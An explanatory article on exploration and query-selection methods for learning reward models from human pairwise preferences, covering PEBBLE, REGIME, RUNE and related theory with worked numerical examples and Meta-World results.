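# Exploration strategies for learning rewards from fewer human preferences

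## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many games the score supplies the reward, but nobody has a good reward formula for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. An agent trained with an approximate formula often earns a high reward but fails at the task. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the formula with human judgement. A person picks the better of two short pieces of behaviour. From many such choices, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict a reward that would explain them.

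A preference query asks someone, called the labeller, to choose between examples of behaviour. Each choice takes the labeller's time, and the total number of queries a method may use is its feedback budget. One way to use fewer queries is to make the agent explore, or try behaviour it would not otherwise try, so that the labeller has something worth comparing.

Work on learning from comparisons goes back at least to 2011, but the early methods handled small problems and often relied on features chosen by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to deep neural networks in Atari games and simulated robots. On eight robot tasks, with about 700 answers per task, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. An average answer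 took three to five seconds, so these experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The same group taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function was available, with 900 queries in under an hour. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still fits a reward model to pairwise choices with the 2017 paper's formula, but changes how the agent gathers its experience.

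### The loop

Most of the robot-control methods in this field repeat five steps.

1. The agent acts. Its policy, the network that turns an observation into an action, runs in the environment, and every step goes into the replay buffer, the store of past experience.
2. A program cuts segments out of the buffer. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, often one or two seconds of behaviour.
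3. A query-selection rule picks pairs of segments, and the labeller says which of the two is better or calls them equal. If the labeller cannot compare them, the program discards the pair.
4. Training refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the reward that the model predicts, which changes how the agent acts, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because the predicted reward changes whenever new answers arrive and the rewards stored in a replay buffer would come from an outdated model. This wastes old experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the agent keep learning from all its past experience by recomputing the reward of every step in the buffer each time the reward model changes. This relabelling improved performance considerably on a simulated four-legged robot.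 For two of the walking and running tasks, *PEBBLE* ran a feedback session every 20,000 steps with 140 queries in each, using its budget of 1,400 queries in ten sessions.

### From answers to rewards

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) point out in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that a comparison reduces a whole run of behaviour to one bit, which doesn't show how much better one run was or which steps made it better. The reward model has to estimate a reward for every step from many such bits.

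The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The model then gives the probability that the labeller prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Only the difference R(A) − R(B) matters here. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings, which estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

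Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one query the loss is

loss = −[ y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

where y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 over segment A and to 1 over segment B. The predicted probability of A is then e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 0.73. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The pressure on the model to change its two sums equals the probability it had given to the answer that did not come, so it is 0.27 in the expected case and 0.73 in the surprising one. An answer that the model could already predict with near certainty teaches it almost nothing, and the labeller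 has spent the same few seconds on it.

Comparisons also cannot determine a unique reward function. When the compared segments have the same length, adding 10 to the predicted reward of every step raises both sums equally, so no answer can distinguish the original reward function from the shifted one. Nabail and colleagues therefore describe the target of learning as a class of reward functions that all yield the same preferences. In practice, programmers fix the scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues normalised the predictions to a constant spread, while Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, limited them to the range from −1 to 1.

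### Two places to save queries

A method can reduce the number of queries it needs by improving either exploration, which determines which behaviours enter the buffer, or query selection, which determines which pair from the buffer the labeller sees. According to Liang and colleagues, earlier attempts to reduce the feedback needed had concentrated on choosing better queries and giving the agent a better starting policy, and few researchers had studied exploration during learning.

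Better selection cannot make up for poor exploration, because a selection rule can only rank comparisons between segments already in the buffer. For example, if a robot arm that has to open a drawer has so far only waved about above the table, every segment in its buffer shows waving. Even the best rule can only find the most informative comparison between two ways of waving, and no answer from the labeller gives the reward model direct evidence on whether pulling the handle is better than pushing it. The model can only extrapolate a reward for pulling from other movements, and if that prediction is low, training won't steer the policy towards trying it.

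Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random. Lee and colleagues observe in *PEBBLE* that such behaviour covers few states and lacks coherence, so people find the resulting queries hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons on the robot tasks from a randomly initialised policy, or 175 queries from a budget of 700. They then kept asking for comparisons as the agent improved. When they instead collected all the queries at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward and was not usable for later behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and played endless identical rallies.

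The benefit of exploration also depends on which pairs are chosen for labelling, though less strictly. An agent with a varied buffer still wastes its labelling budget if it keeps sending the labeller pairs whose outcome the reward model already predicts.

### Uniform, entropy and disagreement selection

The ideal rule would choose the query whose answer most improves the agent. Finding that query would require working out how the agent would behave after every possible answer, which is infeasible, so researchers use substitutes that take less computation. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the standard comparison of these substitutes, includes three basic ones, which work as follows.

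Uniform selection draws pairs from the buffer at random. Entropy-based selection draws a large random batch and keeps the pairs for which the predicted probability p that one segment is preferred is closest to 0.5. The entropy of the prediction, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals one bit, and is zero when p is 0 or 1. Disagreement-based selection also starts from a random batch but uses an ensemble of reward models. Each model predicts the outcome of each pair, and the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance are kept. Christiano and colleagues used three models and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed to the labeller.

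The models in an ensemble have to differ somehow, or their predictions would always match. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on a different random resample of the answers. Liang and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same answers but with different random starting weights and training batches. Where the answers determine the reward, the models should converge on similar predictions. Elsewhere they keep some of their initial differences, and the spread in their predictions is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove.

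A small example separates entropy from disagreement. Three reward models give the probability that the labeller prefers the left-hand segment, for two different pairs:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.107 |
| Pair Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

The mean is 0.5 for both pairs, so a rule that uses the entropy of the averaged prediction rates them equal. The variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3, about 0.107, for pair X and zero for pair Y, so a disagreement rule picks X. That seems the better choice because Models 1 and 3 make opposite predictions on X, and a clear answer will be strong evidence against one of them. On pair Y, all three models rate the segments as equally good, and if they are right, the labeller can only report a tie or choose at random. But the models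 may all be wrong, since three models that have learned nothing about a kind of behaviour can agree by accident, and an ensemble this small cannot reveal when this happens.

These rules improve results on some tasks but not others. Christiano and colleagues called their variance rule a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. In *PEBBLE*, both entropy and disagreement beat random selection on the four-legged robot and generally did better on the harder robot-arm tasks, but made little difference on the simpler ones. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, which did no better than random selection. On the four-legged robot, entropy and disagreement selection led to more ties than the other rules but still produced better agents, apparently because the reward model learned more from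 a tie on an uncertain pair than from a clear preference on a predictable one.

### Feedback efficiency and sample efficiency

Feedback efficiency is how well the agent performs for a given number of preference queries, and sample efficiency is how well it performs for a given number of environment steps. A method that solves a task with 1,000 queries and two million steps is more feedback-efficient but less sample-efficient than one that needs 2,000 queries and one million steps.

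How closely the number of queries is tied to the number of environment steps depends on the set-up. In the theoretical setting of Pavlovic and colleagues, every query requires two new runs from the same starting point, so each saved query also saves a fixed number of steps. With a replay buffer, a query requires no new steps because the segments already exist, so the two numbers can vary separately. Exploration can then use more steps to reduce the number of queries. For example, unsupervised pre-training, in which the agent practises before the first query, uses thousands of steps and no feedback.

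Researchers measure sample efficiency by fixing the number of queries and plotting performance against steps. They measure feedback efficiency by training the same method under several query budgets and comparing the results. *B-Pref* does this by dividing the agent's true return, its total reward, by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A paper that reports only learning curves at one generous query budget therefore provides little evidence of how many queries the method saves.

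Whether it is worth reducing the number of queries depends partly on cost. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in feedback already brought diminishing returns. Their estimate assumed simulated games and unskilled labellers, and it seems less applicable to later robot-arm tasks, where budgets rose to tens of thousands of queries.

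### Meta-World and the scripted teacher

Many of those tasks come from *Meta-World*, a benchmark that Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) originally built to study agents that learn many skills at once. It contains 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm on a table top, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The agent observes 39 numbers, mainly the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and controls the gripper's movement and the force of its fingers. Each task has a dense reward between 0 and 10, meaning that the agent gets some reward for partial progress, such as reaching towards the object. Success is defined separately, typically as the object ending up within a few centimetres of its goal, and preference-learning papers usually report the success rate.

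Meta-World scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the maintainers at some point replaced the original reward functions without documenting the change. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran several multi-task algorithms under both versions. One algorithm's average success rate on a set of ten tasks was 26% with the old rewards and 74% with the new. They did not test preference-based methods, but those methods usually get their simulated answers from the same reward functions, so the version can affect them too. Comparisons within a single paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers.

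The simulated answers come from a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and prefers the one with the larger sum. The agent never sees this reward. Scripted teachers make large experiments possible. *PEBBLE* used up to 50,000 queries on the two hardest arm tasks. A person taking three to five seconds per query would need 42 to 69 hours to answer that many for a single training run, and *PEBBLE* repeated every experiment ten times. Because the true reward is known, researchers can also score the finished agent exactly.

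In its basic form, a scripted teacher is unrealistic because, unlike a person, it never makes a mistake or declines to answer. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better because their instructions told them to favour an upright posture. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy tasks, and gives a maze example in which the person's answer took account of the direction of travel and the script's did not. By contrast, in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the comparison methods did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones. A reduction in comparisons measured with a scripted teacher may therefore be too high or too low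 an estimate for human labellers.

Dense rewards also distort experiments on exploration. If the arm misses the drawer in both segments, a scripted teacher using a dense reward still prefers the one where the gripper finished slightly nearer the handle. A person may well have no preference. Experiments with scripted teachers therefore probably understate the benefit of not using a labeller's time until the agent has done something interesting.

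## Exploring before the first question

Before the labeller has answered anything, the reward model's predictions are arbitrary, so the policy has nothing useful to aim for. Its near-random behaviour makes for poor queries, and Lee and colleagues point out in *PEBBLE* that such an agent uses up many of them before it makes any progress. Other researchers had given the agent demonstrations of the task, but these are often hard to obtain. Another option is to start with a rough reward written by a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. In *PEBBLE*, which needs neither, the agent first practises without any task reward, and the first query comes only when the buffer holds varied behaviour.

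### A bonus for unfamiliar states

During practice the agent earns an exploration bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the visited states,

H(s) = −E[log p(s)]

where p(s) is the density of visits around state s. Entropy is low if the agent keeps returning to a few states and high if its visits spread out evenly.

Nobody can calculate p(s) directly for a robot with many joint angles and velocities, so *PEBBLE* estimates it from distances. For each state, the program finds the k-th nearest state in the buffer. If that neighbour is close, then k recorded states lie within a small ball, and the density is high. More exactly, the density is roughly k divided by the number of recorded states times the volume of the ball. Taking the negative logarithm leaves the log of the ball's radius, apart from constants. The bonus for a state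 s, whose k-th nearest neighbour is sᵏ, is therefore

bonus(s) = log ‖s − sᵏ‖

Suppose a gripper slides along a rail and has so far stopped at 10, 12, 13, 15 and 40 cm. With k = 2, the bonus depends on the distance to the second-nearest stop:

| New position | Two nearest stops | Distance to the second | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm | 13 and 15 cm | 1 cm | 0 |
| 42 cm | 40 and 15 cm | 27 cm | 3.30 |
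| 70 cm | 40 and 15 cm | 55 cm | 4.01 |
| 70 cm, after more stops at 68 and 71 cm | 71 and 68 cm | 2 cm | 0.69 |

The agent gets the largest bonus for going to the empty end of the rail, and that bonus shrinks after a few visits. Using the second-nearest neighbour makes the estimate less sensitive to stray visits. With k = 1, the single earlier stop at 40 cm would have reduced the bonus at 42 cm from 3.30 to 0.69.

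The idea comes from Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, who reasoned that a general exploration strategy must be likely to visit any state that a later task might reward. Their agents learned from images, where distances between raw pixels mean little, so they measured distances between compressed versions of the images and averaged over all k neighbours. The agents practised for 5 million steps. *PEBBLE* measures distances between the robot's state variables and ends this practice after 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes on the walking tasks. Lee and colleagues include these steps in their learning curves, so the comparison with other methods accounts for them.

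### Querying and relabelling

The policy and the buffer carry over from practice into the main phase. This phase follows the usual loop, with the buffer relabelled after each update of the reward model.

This relabelling matters because *PEBBLE* trains its policy with soft actor-critic, which uses a second network, the Q-network, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. The Q-network learns from stored steps, each of which includes a reward. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.6 to a step in which the robot leans forward, and after another hundred answers the model gives −0.4 to the same movement. Without relabelling, the buffer would contain 0.6 for early steps and −0.4 for later ones, and the Q-network would learn from both. Relabelling changes all of them to −0.4, which takes some computing but no new steps or queries.

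Relabelling also lets the agent learn the task from the steps it took in search of novelty, because those steps receive a task reward as soon as the first answers arrive. An algorithm that learns only from fresh experience has to discard them and keeps only the policy that exploration produced.

### How much the practice helps

Lee and colleagues tested *PEBBLE* on three simulated walking and running tasks and six Meta-World tasks, using a scripted teacher:

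| Tasks | Segment length | Feedback budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run, Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk | 50 steps | 400 to 1,400 queries |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 10 steps | 2,500 to 10,000 queries |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 10 steps | 25,000 to 50,000 queries |

On the walking and running tasks, *PEBBLE* matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, using 1,400 queries. It also matched soft actor-critic on all six arm tasks. The comparison method, Preference PPO, was a new version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. It used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. On the walking and running tasks, Preference PPO received more feedback than *PEBBLE* but still fell short of PPO trained on the true reward.

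Most of this comparison does not isolate exploration, because *PEBBLE* also differs from Preference PPO in its learning algorithm, use of old experience and query selection. The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, gives better evidence. On Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries, adding practice to a version that already relabelled its buffer made the agent learn faster and walk better by the end of training. Lee and colleagues also added practice to Preference PPO and found that it helped on Quadruped-walk and Walker-walk. Since PPO cannot reuse the practice steps, that gain must have come from a better starting policy, more informative early queries, or both.

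None of these experiments measures how many queries practice saves. That would require running the method with and without practice at several query budgets, but the ablation used only one budget on one task. That task was not an arm task, so the 50,000-query results cannot show whether practice helped on arm tasks.

Lee and colleagues also answered queries themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per experiment. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. The reduction for the backflip is impressive, but the labellers had designed the method, and they did not test a version without practice for comparison.

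### Losing the gains at the first reward update

The agent can quickly forget what it learned while practising. *PEBBLE* keeps the policy from that practice but resets the Q-network. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RIME* that performance then dropped sharply as the agent switched to the learned reward. The new Q-network learns from a reward model trained on only a few answers, some possibly wrong, and it makes the policy worse. The drop was clearest when the scripted teacher gave wrong answers.

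One remedy is to train the reward model during practice to predict the exploration bonus, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The reward model and the Q-network then both start from the goal the agent has been pursuing. The program can therefore keep all three networks, and the labeller's answers gradually change that goal.

On Walker-walk with 500 queries and 10% wrong answers, this change alone raised the average return from 749 to 821. Results varied by about 100 points between the five runs, so the difference could be chance. The change had a larger effect when combined with *RIME*'s filter for wrong answers, raising the return from 688 to 909. On Button Press at the same error rate, the change alone made no difference. These results suggest that the benefit of practice depends partly on how the agent moves from practice to the task, although Cheng and colleagues studied this mainly with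 unreliable answers.

The basic method is still in use. For example, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses the same nearest-neighbour bonus because the policy has no other guidance before the reward model exists.

### Collecting everything before buying labels

*PEBBLE* has no mathematical guarantee. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) analyses a stricter version of the same plan, in which the agent finishes collecting behaviour before the labeller answers any queries. The paper calls this exploration reward-agnostic because it uses no information about the reward.

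The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The reward of a step is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed or energy use. Only the weights are unknown.
- The labeller compares complete runs, and the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The agent has a procedure that can explore without a reward and learn an accurate model of the environment's transitions, meaning where each action leads.

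Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows.

1. The agent explores and learns the transition model.
2. The program uses the model to predict the average features of a run under each policy. It then picks the pair of policies whose features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and repeats this until it has N pairs.
3. The agent runs each pair of policies once in the environment.
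4. People label all N pairs of runs.
5. The program finds the weights that make the answers most probable, and computes the best policy for the resulting reward.

Step 2 chooses each pair using a matrix Σ that records which directions the earlier pairs cover. If x is the difference between two policies' average features, the pair's score is xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and choosing the pair adds xxᵀ to Σ. In an example with two features, distance travelled and energy used, Σ starts as the identity matrix. One pair of policies differs by 2 in distance and 0 in energy, so x = (2, 0) and its score is 4. Another pair has x = (0, 1) and a score of 1. The program picks the distance pair, which changes the first entry of Σ from 1 to 5. The distance pair's score is now 4/5 = 0.8, so the program next picks the energy pair, which still scores 1. The program never needs an answer from the labeller to choose these pairs,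 because the scores depend only on features.

### The label bound

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, REGIME finds a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible if the number of labels is of the order of

κ²d² / ε²

This leaves out logarithmic factors and terms for the length of a run and the size of the features and weights. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of labels needed. If 1,000 labels were enough for an error of 0.2, an error of 0.1 would take about 4,000. Opinion polls scale the same way, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents.

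The bound contains neither the number of states S nor the number of actions A. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, from 2021, needed a label for every pair of runs, and its number of pairs was of the order of

(S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε²

The S²Ad part comes from learning the transitions. A person's preference contains no information about where an action leads, so labels on those runs are largely wasted. REGIME needs just as many runs in total but requires labels only for the κ²d² part.

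How much this saves depends on κ, which measures how hard it is to learn from the most one-sided comparisons. It is the inverse of the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest possible difference in reward between two runs. If that difference is 1, κ is about 5. If it is 5, κ is about 150, because the labeller almost always gives the same answer, so each answer adds little information. For an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 features, S²Ad is 400,000. With κ at 5.1, the label term is about 2,600, and REGIME needs about 1/155 as many labels as the earlier algorithm. With κ at 150, the label term is about 2.3 million, and REGIME needs only about 15% fewer labels. These formulas omit constants that would change the totals.

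Zhan and colleagues propose reducing this problem by having people compare two actions in the same state. The relevant difference is then the reward the agent loses by taking one wrong action and acting perfectly afterwards, which is usually much less than the reward of a whole run.

The bound also depends on knowing a short list of suitable features. Without one, the general solution is to give every combination of state and action its own feature. Then d = SA, which is 400 in the example above, and the number of labels again grows with the size of the environment. Robot experiments like those in *PEBBLE* use a neural network instead of hand-written features, and the theorem does not cover that case.

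REGIME asks for all its labels at once, after choosing runs that cover every direction in which the reward could vary. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on early queries was of little use later, but their early queries came from an agent that had not explored, so the finding may not apply to REGIME. *PEBBLE* combines practice before the first query with further queries as the agent improves.

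REGIME is also impractical as it stands. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding the best pair of policies in step 2 is computationally intractable even in small environments with finitely many states. Their alternative draws random reward weights, with more variation in directions that earlier comparisons have not covered, and trains a policy for each draw with an ordinary learning algorithm. It needs about κd³/ε² queries, which is fewer than REGIME by a factor of κ but more by a factor of d. It also requires a full round of policy training for every query.

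A second version by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collects runs in batches and sends only the most informative pairs to the labeller, who can answer each batch in parallel. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with scripted answers, it performed best of their three variants and used far fewer queries. The task is very simple. This version also continues exploring after the first question, using earlier answers as a guide.

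### The price in environment steps

Exploring without a reward takes more steps than exploring with one. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward specified later, compared with SA/ε² when it knows the reward from the start. In an environment with 1,000 states, that is 1,000 times as many. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that when transitions can change over the course of an episode of H steps, every algorithm needs at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward, a minimum that existing algorithms already achieve.

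The extra factor of S comes from preparing for every possible reward. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that, for small ε, SAH³/ε² episodes are enough if the reward belongs to a limited list fixed in advance. The agent sees no reward while exploring, yet it needs no more episodes than an agent that knows the reward. A preference learner falls between the two cases, since its reward is unknown but usually not arbitrary.

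Maximising entropy, as *PEBBLE* does, is an inefficient way to guarantee full coverage. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over 1,000 states has an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.908. If it misses one state and visits the rest evenly, its entropy falls only to log 999, or 6.907, even if the missing state is the one where the gripper holds the handle. Jin and colleagues could guarantee coverage only by maximising entropy to within about 1/S of the optimum, where S is the number of states. The number of episodes they showed to be sufficient then grew with S⁵, though fewer may be enough. Ridel and Cohen instead maximise the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities, which falls to minus infinity if the agent never visits a reachable state.

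### Coverage without a task

A more basic objection is that most of the states the agent covers may be irrelevant to the task. Under the theory, the agent can ignore states it can hardly ever reach, but it must still cover irrelevant states that are easy to reach, because without a reward it cannot tell which states are irrelevant.

A Meta-World observation contains 39 numbers. Splitting the range of each into two halves gives 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion. Many are physically impossible, but 10,000 steps of practice can still cover only a tiny fraction of the rest. The distance measure can also favour the wrong movements. Swinging the gripper 50 cm through empty air changes the state far more than pulling a drawer open by 5 cm, so it will tend to earn a larger bonus, even though the labeller cares about the drawer.

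Some evidence for this concern comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration*, report that when an agent has a task reward, adding an entropy bonus pushes it towards low-value states, and that the problem is worse when the valuable states occupy a small region. The states in which a robot arm grasps a handle are a typical example. By contrast, a walking robot has to control its whole body, so practice moving its legs in many ways is useful for almost anything the labeller might want. This may be why practice helped on Quadruped-walk, and is a reason not to assume the same benefit on arm tasks.

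Broad coverage is easier to justify when the agent will learn several tasks. Zhan and colleagues note that the same runs can be used for many rewards, as long as the rewards share the same features. Each new task then needs new labels but no new exploration. Broad coverage is harder to justify for a single task, especially on a physical robot where steps are slow or risky. Nabail and colleagues collect no experience in advance and learn the reward and the environment together, which they consider a more realistic test of feedback efficiency. Exploration bonuses applied during training can also use the labeller's earlier answers to guide the agent's exploration.

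## Disagreement between reward models as an exploration bonus

Liang and colleagues designed RUNE (Reward Uncertainty for Exploration), which gives the agent a bonus in states where several reward models, all trained on the labeller's answers, predict different rewards. Once the answers have established that a robot arm earns little by waving in empty air, the models should make similar predictions for any new way of waving, so RUNE's bonus there should be small. A novelty bonus does not depend on the answers, so it would still reward the arm for reaching new positions. If no answer yet bears on pulling a drawer's handle, the models' predictions for pulling should differ more, and RUNE's bonus should be larger.

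RUNE extends *PEBBLE*, and the agent still practises before the first query. *PEBBLE* already trains three reward models to choose its queries, so RUNE needs no further networks.

### How the bonus works

Each of the three reward models predicts a reward for taking action a in state s. The policy then trains on

total reward = mean(s, a) + βₜ · std(s, a)

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the three predictions, and βₜ is the weight of the bonus at training step t. The weight starts at 0.05 and decays exponentially:

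βₜ = 0.05 · (1 − ρ)ᵗ

Liang and colleagues tried three values of the decay rate ρ, which give very different amounts of exploration:

| Decay rate ρ | Steps until the weight halves | Weight after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 690 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0001 | about 6,900 | 0.018 |
| 0.00001 | about 69,000 | 0.045 |

With 10,000 steps between feedback sessions, the fastest decay rate removes the bonus almost entirely before the next session, while the slowest keeps it going through many sessions.

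After each session, the program relabels the replay buffer as in *PEBBLE*, but stores both the mean and the standard deviation of the reward models' predictions. If the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for some step and, after more answers, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the stored standard deviation falls from 0.245 to 0.041, and the agent has less reason to return there. The reward models don't change between sessions, so training can read both numbers from the buffer.

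Unlike the nearest-neighbour bonus, RUNE's bonus does not shrink just because the agent revisits a place. Only new answers from the labeller can reduce the disagreement between reward models. The agent can therefore keep returning to an uncertain place and fill the buffer with segments from it. Liang and colleagues also chose queries by disagreement, so the labeller is likely to see some of those segments. But any disagreement that remains when the feedback budget runs out is permanent, and without the decay it would keep distracting the agent from the task.

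### What so small a bonus can do

For the earlier action with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the bonus at the starting weight is 0.05 × 0.245, or about 0.012, for a total of 0.512. If all three models predict 0.52 for another action, that action earns no bonus but still has the higher total. Because all predictions lie between −1 and 1, the bonus can never exceed about 0.047, which it approaches when two models predict nearly 1 and the third predicts nearly −1.

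A small bonus can still matter if the agent collects it at every step. Suppose two regions both have a mean predicted reward of 0.5 per step, but the models agree in one, while their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.245 in the other. If the agent discounts reward by 1% per step, a steady reward is worth 100 times its single-step value, and the bonus in the uncertain region is worth about 1.2 in total. The agent would therefore take three steps at a reward of 0.2 each to get there, even though it gives up about 0.9 in reward compared with staying where it is.

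However, if all three models predict 0.52 per step in the familiar region, its advantage of 0.02 per step also adds up to 2.0, and the agent stays there. RUNE's bonus therefore mainly affects the choice between behaviours that the reward models rate almost equally on average.

Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm in *PEBBLE*, makes the effect of the bonus more gradual. It chooses actions at random, with odds that grow exponentially with an action's estimated value divided by a temperature, which starts at 0.1. At that temperature, if two actions differ in estimated value by 0.012, the algorithm is about 13% more likely to choose the higher-valued one than the other, and if they differ by 1.2, it chooses the higher-valued one almost every time.

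The small bonus limits what the agent can discover. If the reward models extrapolate a clearly lower average reward for pulling the handle than for waving, 0.012 per step won't make the agent pull it, however much the three predictions differ. A larger weight would help in that case, but the agent would also spend more time on behaviour that the labeller dislikes.

### Comparison with novelty bonuses

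Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three existing exploration bonuses, adding each to *PEBBLE* on Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher:

- State entropy keeps a k-th-nearest-neighbour bonus, like the one in *PEBBLE*'s practice phase, throughout training.
- Dynamics disagreement uses five networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. The bonus is the variance of their predictions.
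- Prediction-error curiosity uses one such network. The bonus is the error of its prediction.

All three made *PEBBLE* learn in fewer environment steps, which suggests that the practice phase, here 9,000 steps, had not provided enough exploration. RUNE learned faster than the other three on every task in the comparison. It also earned a higher return on Pick Place, a harder task in which the arm must grasp and move an object.

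The reason RUNE did better is less clear. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the information the reward models contain about the labeller's preferences. But they started every bonus at a weight of 0.05 and tuned only the decay rate and, for state entropy, the number k. The four bonuses have different units. One is a spread of rewards between −1 and 1 and another is a distance between robot states, so a weight that suits one may be far too large or too small for another.

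### Success with different query budgets

To measure feedback efficiency, Liang and colleagues trained agents with and without RUNE under at least two query budgets per task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final success rate over five runs. The base method was *PEBBLE* on every task except Button Press, where it was Preference PPO.

| Task | Queries | Base method | With RUNE |
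|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 |
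| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE had the higher average in twelve of the fourteen settings, and in the other two both versions always succeeded. On all seven tasks, RUNE with the smaller budget did at least as well as the base method with twice as many queries. This is limited evidence that RUNE halves the feedback needed, because the base method often lost little when its own budget was halved. On Sweep Into, for example, *PEBBLE* averaged 0.80 with either budget, so the second 5,000 queries did not improve its average. Door Close is clearer evidence that RUNE needs fewer queries, because *PEBBLE* fell from 1.00 to 0.80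 when its budget was halved and RUNE stayed at 1.00.

Even that difference could come from a single run. Four complete successes and one complete failure would give exactly 0.80 ± 0.40, which is the result for *PEBBLE* on Door Close with 500 queries and on Sweep Into with 10,000. On Door Unlock, the spreads of 0.40 to 0.45 are about three times RUNE's advantage. On Button Press with 10,000 queries, the increase from 0.35 to 0.51 is smaller than the spread of either version.

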